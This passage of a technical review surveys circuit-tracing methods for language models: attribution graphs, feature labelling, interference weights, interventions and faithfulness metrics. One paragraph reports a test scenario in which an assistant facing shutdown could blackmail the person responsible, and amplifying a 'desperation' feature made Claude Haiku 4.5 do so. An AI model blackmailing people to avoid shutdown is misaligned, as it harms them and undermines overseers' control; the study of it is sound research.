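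Circuits in the sparse models are much smaller. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. In attribution graphs, the average edge depended on 3.4 times fewer heads. Finding those heads took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed links contribute exactly zero.

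For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect from the "large" features to the logit of "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys of the five heads, while the queries came mainly from features for bracketed tokens, active at the last position. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku for a similar prompt in French, where suppressing "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of its opposite. However, the "opposite" features in Haiku affected the queries rather than the keys, so the two models may not use the same mechanism.

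The same doubt applies to the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse model to match the original's output probabilities, but a model can produce the same outputs through different computations, and training for fewer links pushes it to reorganise those computations. A trace of the sparse model explains a model that people could use in place of the original, but it is only a hypothesis about why the original attended where it did.

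## Saying what each component and connection does

An attribution graph identifies the features behind a logit only by layer and number. To explain the logit, an analyst has to work out what each feature responds to, how it affects later features and the output, and which of its connections also hold on other prompts.

### Labelling a feature

Ameisen and colleagues label features by hand, using three kinds of evidence:

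- The texts that activate the feature. They read the passages where it is most active, along with others where it is less active.
- The tokens it promotes, meaning those whose logits it directly raises most. These are usually more informative for features in later layers.
- Its neighbours in the graph, meaning the nodes that activate it and the nodes it affects.

The most useful evidence depends on the type of feature:

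| Type | Where it is common | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature | Early layers | Active on one token or a few related ones | "Digital" |
| Output feature | Late layers | Promotes one token or a few related ones | "say DAG" |
| Abstract feature | Middle layers | Needs its contexts and neighbours as well | "partway through an acronym" |

Output features are easy to mistake for input features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a feature in layer 20 is most active at "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On other prompts it is also active at "the" and "as", and most strongly at a "the" directly before "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore label it "say capital". It is also active at an "is" before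 "Austin", so "say a capital" may be closer.

A label only has to describe what the feature does on the prompt being studied. Ameisen and colleagues put one feature in a "Michael Jordan" group even though it is more active on the word "synergy". The label is reasonable for a prompt about Jordan but would be wrong in most other graphs.

Activating texts and promoted tokens also share a weakness that *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls locality bias. Both describe a component at the token where it is active, but its causes may be much earlier in the text and its effects much later. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

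### Grouping features into supernodes

Learned features are often narrower than the steps an analyst wants to describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became narrower as the transcoder got larger. To show "say 'during'" as a single step, an analyst has to combine several features into a supernode.

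The best grouping depends on the analyst's claim. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, and at other times group features that have similar edges or similar effects on the logits. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their output vectors or their edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

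Supernodes make a graph readable but can hide parts of the mechanism. If one member adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 2, the supernode has an effect of +1, and the diagram doesn't show that its members have opposite effects. Supernodes also make it hard to tell whether a mechanism is the same on two prompts. Both graphs might have a "say 'during'" supernode but share no "during" features.

### Automating the labels

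Annotating one graph by hand can take an hour or two, as Patel, Zhang and Hu note in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then sort the descriptions into named groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

They compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a judge model had to pick which of ten features belonged to a given group, using only written descriptions. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. In another test, it had to identify the texts that activate a group's features and scored 82% for both. The first test favours the automated method, which groups features by their descriptions. A person might group two features because they have the same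 edges, even if their descriptions differ.

The method found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. But it ignores each feature's layer, position and edges. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the steps researchers had already found.

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, relies on fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The program then measures where each feature is most active on these probes and assigns it one of four roles:

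| Role | Where the feature is most active | Example name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | The same content word on most probes | Texas |
| Concept | Several related content words | City |
| Say X | Words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | No particular token | (containing) related |

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Every label follows from a stated threshold, so a researcher can check why a feature got its label. However, Birardi and Paulo set these thresholds using pilot examples and did not measure how much the results depend on the thresholds.

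The researchers tested the groups by suppressing the features for one US state and amplifying those for another. They tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair of states. In 73% of 2,450 swaps, at least one combination made the model give the new state's capital. Random features from the same layers succeeded in 0.7% of swaps, and features chosen only for their high influence succeeded in 4.2%. On other subjects, the success rate was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters.

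Human labels were available only for the Dallas graph. When Birardi and Paulo replaced each of the other 49 states with Texas, the automated groups succeeded on 40 and the human groups on 38. This comparison covers only half of each swap, because the features they suppressed came from automated groups in both cases.

ADAG avoids locality bias by grouping neurons according to measured causes and effects. For each neuron, it calculates how much of the activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. It then scores the similarity of two neurons like this:

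similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

A measures how similar two neurons' inputs are, and C measures how similar their effects are. Negative values are set to zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same tokens (A = 0.9) but tend to push the outputs in opposite directions (C = −0.3). A plain average would give 0.3, but this formula gives zero, which helps keep them in separate groups. With standard clustering methods, 10–23% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with at most 0.1% with this formula.

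ADAG also has language models describe each group, then scores each description by how well another model can use it to predict the group's inputs or effects. On the capitals task, the automated descriptions were about as good as human ones for inputs (average correlations of 0.77 versus 0.78) and better for effects (0.81 versus 0.65). The automated descriptions have an advantage because ADAG generates several and keeps the one with the best score.

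### Edges and global weights

An edge in an attribution graph is specific to one prompt. Between two features at the same position, however, part of it comes from a virtual weight V that is the same on every prompt. This is the weight of the direct route along the residual stream, without any attention heads. If we ignore normalisation, then for a cross-layer transcoder:

V = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

The sum is over the vectors the source writes before the target's layer, and e_t is the vector the target uses to read the stream. The direct part of the edge is V times the source's activation.

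Interference creates large virtual weights even between unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of connections in their 18-layer model against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text.

They call their correction for interference target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It amounts to multiplying V by the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to how active the target is. Here are three connections with invented numbers:

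| Connection | V | Weighted average activation of source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two related features, often active together | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Two unrelated features, never active together | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A source that always keeps its target inactive | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the second connection, but it gives the same score to the third, which is a real mechanism. A mechanism of this kind occurs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and things suppress a "can't answer" feature. An account of why the model makes up an answer therefore has to include an inactive feature. Ameisen and colleagues found this suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

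### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

To identify interference weights more directly, Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term, and rewrote the whole model as about 331 million virtual weights. These weights connect tokens and positions to features, and connect tokens, positions and features to the logits, either directly or through attention heads. Another set of weights determines where the heads attend.

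They scored each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises, on average, when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight w that affects a single logit:

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² p(1 − p)]

Here s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability of the token it promotes. In an invented example where s is 1, a weight of 1 that promotes a token with a probability of 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0005. A weight of 0.5 that promotes a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, which is 40 times as high.

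The model's tokenizer splits "ACETYLCHOLINE" so that "IN" comes just before the final "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", which promote plausible capitalised endings such as "T" and "E".

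Some large weights are helpful. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text promote Chinese characters and punctuation. But an analyst can't tell from a weight's size whether it is helpful or interference.

Effectiveness is a better but imperfect guide. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each group of weights the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

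Effectiveness can also detect suppression, because it measures what would happen without a weight, including whether an inactive feature would become active. For example, one feature in the model is strongly active only at line breaks in computer code. Other whitespace tokens attend to similar code, which would tend to activate the feature there too, but strong negative weights from those tokens prevent this.

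Turner, Wu and Batson then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss, which was originally 3.38:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.07 |

These results are good for pruning but discouraging for anyone who wants to read the weights. Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 17 for every parameter in the original model. A better pruning method might not help much, because 47.6% of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Most of those helped very little, and the researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that would still be about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They conclude that the model needs to be split into different units, and that removing interference from the current ones won't be enough.

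### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a much easier case. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. On this task, the plot completely describes what activates a feature.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains separate paths for the final digit and the size of the answer:

- Ones digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
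- Magnitude: features for the approximate size of each number feed two paths, one more precise than the other, which lead to a feature for sums near 92.

Together these determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, for example, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

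Ameisen and colleagues call features like "6 + 9" lookup table features. The model needs them because no feature can recognise a sum in general directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold, so its pre-activation for x + y, measured from that threshold, has the form

h(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + c

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain f(1), f(2), g(3), g(4) and two copies of c. Now suppose a feature is meant to be active whenever the sum is 5. It must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, which means the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

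A lookup feature avoids this problem because it has to detect only one combination of digits. Let f(6) = 1, g(9) = 1 and c = −1.5, with f and g equal to zero for all other digits. The pre-activation is 0.5 when both digits are present and −0.5 or lower otherwise, so the feature is active only for 6 and 9. A "sum ends in 5" feature can then combine the outputs of several lookup features, including those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

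Even on this simple task, Ameisen and colleagues made labelling mistakes when they relied on text examples. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because the next number in the examples ended in 5, which fits both labels. A sum such as 37 + 58 distinguishes them, since it should activate a "sum ends in 5" feature but not a "6 + 9" feature. In the trace, the wrong label would make the model appear to recognise the sum in one step, which the parallelogram constraint rules out.

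The researchers also had trouble telling apart approximate-size features of different scales. They expect labelling to be even harder in areas such as refusals, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features and nobody can test every possible input.

### Using later connections to check a label

In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic showed that a feature's connections to later features can help distinguish features that look alike. On a prompt asking for the colour of grass in one word, two features seemed to represent green, because both were active on text about green and promoted tokens related to green. But suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

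The researchers used TWERA to rank the later features that each of the two features connects to. The feature that mattered connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, which suggested that it would matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

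They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
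| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did only slightly better than chance when given activating texts and promoted tokens, the usual evidence for a label. Later connections helped more than promoted tokens, but the best score was still far from 0. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the lists of connections come from TWERA, so they probably leave out many features that a candidate suppresses.

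The researchers also used these connections to examine features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part. Only one candidate feature connected to later features that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. That feature was also the only one that made the model blackmail the person when the researchers amplified it.

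## Testing a trace against the model

Amplifying the desperation feature was an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 itself. An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about how the original model works until someone tests its steps in the original with the same kind of experiment.

### The right answer by another route

Two models can agree on every activation and logit and still compute them differently. Suppose that in the original model a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature to the same strength, and "Texas" adds twice its activation to the logit of "Austin". In the replacement, "Dallas" also activates "Texas", but it is "Dallas" that adds to the logit. With an activation of 3 for "Dallas", the models look identical until someone suppresses "Texas":

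| | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "Texas" | 3 | 3 |
| Added to the "Austin" logit | 6 | 6 |
| Added to the "Austin" logit with "Texas" set to zero | 0 | 6 |

Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models' responses to such changes match. They point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function, in which case it would make large errors on unusual inputs.

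A replacement model can match the original model's outputs without matching its mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets two requirements for a replacement model: it should explain the behaviour on its own, and changing it should have the same effect as changing the original. But the paper's measures of replacement quality, KL divergence and agreement on the top token, test only the first requirement.

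*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% output agreement between a model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement, on prompts from the paper's own tasks. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model. The high agreement makes poor transcoders a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule them out, because the replacement could reach the same tokens through different steps.

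### Suppressing and amplifying features

To test a graph, researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph implies. Multiplying the activation by 0 removes the feature, multiplying by −1 reverses its contribution, and multiplying by 5 amplifies it. A good test also specifies what should stay the same. In the "Michael Jordan" graph, for example, one path to "basketball" starts at the name and another at the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other path's features, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

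Features from a cross-layer transcoder make this harder, because each one writes to many layers. Adding its output at every layer during a run could count the same effect twice, since the change at layer 2 may already produce part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature changed.
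2. Run the original model with those outputs held fixed, and keep its original attention patterns.
3. Let the MLPs after the range recompute, and measure the later features and the logits.

This method makes some of the graph's edges almost impossible to refute. Suppose the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token. Suppressing A will weaken B nearly automatically, because the edge from A to B measures the same linear effect that the experiment produces. The effects on C and the token are the informative results. The experiment also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it can't detect any effect of A on where the heads attend.

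### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) contains the best-known test of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or memorised the answer from similar sentences.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. They then suppressed one group at a time:

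| Group suppressed | Features that weakened | Features largely unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "say a capital" |
| "capital" | "say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" |

The answers also changed in sensible ways. The model named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and it gave answers that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

Suppression alone leaves some doubt, since almost any damage to a model can make it answer incorrectly. Swapping features is a stricter test because the model must produce a particular new answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

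This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, because the result would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. It doesn't show that the model relies only on the two-step route, and Lindsey and colleagues believe that a shortcut operates alongside it. Swaps in which the new place was not a US state needed larger activations, and the researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

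An experiment can also test where in the text a feature matters. In the couplet that Haiku ends with "rabbit", the planning appears in the graph at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, testing one token position at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. The other positions served as a control, because a change strong enough to force "green" from any position would have worked there too.

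### Strength and choice of layer

These tests confirm the direction of an effect much better than its size. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change an answer, so researchers have to set them to negative multiples of their normal values. When they add a feature that was inactive, they often use activations well above its normal range. In the acronym example, reversing the feature for "A in second place" had only a minor effect on "DAG", and the researchers had to use a factor of −5 to see a clear effect.

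Ameisen and colleagues suspect they have to intervene more strongly because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They may be right, but a strong intervention can also take the model outside its normal range, where a feature might change the answer through a path it doesn't normally use. The researchers also usually change whole groups of features at once, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. All of this makes a positive result easier to get. In principle, a graph implies how much any single feature should affect any other, but these experiments don't test that.

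### Checking whole graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks that don't depend on choosing an interesting path. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence on the logit, summed over all paths, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both were better predictors than its activation. This supports using influence to prune the graph.

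Another test compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect of ablating it on those features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.72, so the graphs rank these effects fairly well. But the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and a ranking can be right even when the sizes are wrong. Some of the agreement probably also comes from direct effects that constrained patching nearly guarantees.

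The hardest check was to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compare how their activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A cosine of 0.8 still leaves 36% of one shift's squared size unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), even when the other is rescaled to fit it as well as possible. Ameisen and colleagues measured a similar error, about 40% of the squared size.

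The errors compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the effect became less accurate gradually, but its size could become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect the cause is normalisation, which the local replacement model holds constant while the original model recalculates it. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures seem to conflict with the successful case studies. The most likely explanation is that the case studies are easier tests, because a graph only has to be roughly right for the expected answer to disappear when researchers suppress a whole group of features. The team concludes that its circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, but that their predictions are much worse many layers after a change. A long chain of features in a graph therefore deserves less trust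 than a short one, unless someone has tested its later steps.

### Recovering a known circuit

Researchers can also test circuit tracing on a behaviour they have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. In the original 2023 study, MLP neurons together raised the logits of years after the start year and lowered those of earlier years.

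Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which reached 59% token accuracy. They made a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the start year over about 100 prompts and measured how much each feature directly added to the logit of every possible ending. These are some of the features they found:

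| Kind of feature | Start years it responds to | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Nearly all, with little difference between them | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| Narrow range | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 | Around 11 |
| Reversed | Below 27 | Low numbers, the opposite of what the task needs |
| Parity | Odd years | Even numbers |

The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. The most influential ones respond to larger numbers in ordinary text, and one even responds to a later date in Roman numerals. But the explanation of the task based on these features is messier than the one based on neurons. The large-number feature promotes 62 even when the start year is 90, and the single-year feature looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. The parity feature is also active before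 the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", and has no clear counterpart in the earlier circuit.

Goodfire can't say whether these differences come from the transcoder or from the choice of prompt. A graph for 1711 will select features that are specific to 11, whereas the original study combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also compared only what the features add to the logits, and did not suppress the features in GPT-2 to see whether its answers changed. The replication therefore shows that a transcoder can divide up a known computation differently, but not which division is closer to what the model does.

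### How an 87% score depends on the method

Wang and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness as 87% by ablating every head outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much that figure owes to details of the method. They left the circuit as it was and changed one choice at a time:

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
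|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole heads | Connections between components | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over other prompts | Value from one other prompt | Lower |
| Token positions | Treated separately | Ablated without distinction | Lower |
| Averaging | Average the logit differences, then take a percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

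The last row involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, a ratio of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

Miller and colleagues tested the circuit as the original study defined it, by connections at particular token positions, and found a median score well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave quite unlike the model on many prompts.

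Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because its weights came from a compiler instead of training. One connection carries information that the model uses only to tell positions apart. The connection seems unnecessary if this information is replaced with its value from another prompt, since positions are the same in every prompt, but it seems essential if the information is replaced with zeros, which breaks the model. Three search algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered its circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the searches.

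The 87% figure therefore depends on both the circuit and the test. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the test precisely and state which task they expect the circuit to perform.

### Statistical tests

A score of 87% also doesn't indicate how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with tests that a circuit can fail. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

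- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model should retain no information about the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

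They applied these tests to two circuits that a compiler had built into small transformers and to four that researchers had found in trained ones:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

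The equivalence test is strict. A circuit that reproduced exactly 90% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would lose every comparison and fail, though most people would call it a good approximation. Passing means only that the test found no significant fault. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

The more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so their scores are not due to chance. But removing about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit did not make them less faithful, so both contain a good deal of surplus.

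Knocking out a circuit proved unreliable as a test by itself. On the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than tasks, replacing activations throughout the model with values from a matched prompt reduced performance less than replacing only those in the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation, which sets activations to zero. A large drop in performance after a knockout can therefore partly reflect the choice of replacement values.

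### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Search methods use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the score ranks them correctly. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, reported that it often doesn't. They compared circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit could do better just by keeping more of the model. Each circuit S got two scores:

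F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's)

Q(S) = share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model

Higher is better for both. To calculate Q, they always replaced the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts. For F, they tried three kinds of replacement: values from other prompts, averages and zeros. The greater-than task was an exception for Q, where any valid later year counted as correct. If B is the circuit with the better Q and W the one with the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

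Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For example, if B matches the model on 98% of new prompts with an average divergence of 0.30, and W matches it on 95% with an average divergence of 0.25, W is more faithful.

Geng and colleagues first made pairs by hand, by exchanging parts of published circuits for parts from outside them. Misranking occurred even here, with no search algorithm involved. They then ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks, including IOI and greater-than, and compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. (Edge-SP, the only one of the four not covered earlier, learns which connections to keep through optimisation.)

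| Method | Misranked: values from other prompts | Misranked: averages | Misranked: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs, so faithfulness is informative in every column, but only slightly in the worst cases. Changing the metric didn't help much. With values from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probability 17.6%.

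The figures of 13.2% to 24.4% overstate the problem because they include near-ties. The circuits in these misranked pairs differed in Q by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values each, so a difference of one point is three runs out of 300. Zero ablation caused more serious errors. Among the hand-made greater-than circuits, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit it ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

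Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit can therefore score well because it works well with the replacement signals, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which Q differed by at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on new prompts. They then restored the original model's signals on some connections outside the circuits, using the same locations for both circuits in a pair, and recalculated F.

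In 96 of the 100 cases, Geng and colleagues found a set of connections whose restoration made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically those feeding a single component, was enough. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets for each pair and counted the case as a success if any of them worked, so 96% is not the success rate of a typical restoration. Restored signals can also supply information that a circuit would not have computed itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

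Their conclusions also depend on Q, which has weaknesses of its own:

- It measures behaviour. A circuit can give the model's answers by a different mechanism, so the circuit with the better Q isn't necessarily the truer explanation.
- It requires replacing signals outside the circuit, so it is subject to the same distortion it helps to expose.
- It counts only the final answer, while KL divergence compares whole distributions. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change can alter Q and barely affect F, and neither score is then wrong.

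Some results support Q. The known circuits in ten partly artificial models scored at least 97%, the published IOI circuit scored 99%, and scores generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a circuit's parts. But the published circuit for Python documentation scored only 34%, and three of the four search methods found circuits that scored higher on average.

These problems mainly affect circuits that researchers run in isolation. Suppressing a few features, as in the Dallas experiment, avoids much of the distortion because it leaves most of the model's signals in place. A very strong intervention can still give later components unusual inputs.

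### A checklist for a published trace

- Did the researchers intervene in the original model, or only in the replacement?
- Did they fix their labels, groups and predictions before they saw the results?
- Did they test effects at least two steps away, and on the model's actual answer?
- Did a swap produce the specific answer they predicted, and did random features of the same strength fail to produce it?
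- How strong was the intervention, and how many strengths and layers did they try before choosing one?
- Did the features that should have stayed the same do so?
- If they report a faithfulness score, what did they ablate, what did they put in its place, and how much did the score vary between prompts?
- Does the circuit beat others of the same size, under more than one kind of ablation?
- How many prompts did they try? Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of theirs, and published examples from among the successes.

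## What a complete trace would need to show

A trace can pass every test on this checklist and still be incomplete. When researchers suppress the "Texas" features and Claude 3.5 Haiku names a different capital, they confirm one route to "Austin". The model may have other routes that nobody has looked for.

### Everything the model uses, and nothing else

A complete trace includes every component the model uses for the prediction and leaves out the rest. Wang and colleagues expressed these two requirements as formulas for a circuit C in a model M. In these formulas, F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and C ∖ K is the circuit without the components in K.

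Completeness: for every set K of components in C, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small.

Minimality requires that, for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

The completeness formula removes the same set of components, K, from the circuit and from the whole model, and requires the two to still behave similarly. If K is empty, it tests only faithfulness. The other sets matter because models have backup components. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers took over. They then built a smaller circuit without the backups and the negative name movers. It was about as faithful as their full circuit, but removing random heads or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

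The full circuit stayed close to the model after those removals. But the researchers also built K one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, and for some of the resulting sets the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The best-known circuit in the field therefore fails the completeness test that its discoverers proposed. Every head in it passed the minimality test, although the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

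Niels and Iván, who worked together in a training programme for AI safety researchers, showed that the formulas can conflict with the plain meaning of "complete" and "minimal". In their example, component A performs the task alone, while two other components always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. With zero ablation, the scores are:

| Circuit | F |
|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 (the full model) | 1 |
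| A alone | 1 |
| A and +1 | 0 |
| A and −1 | 0 |

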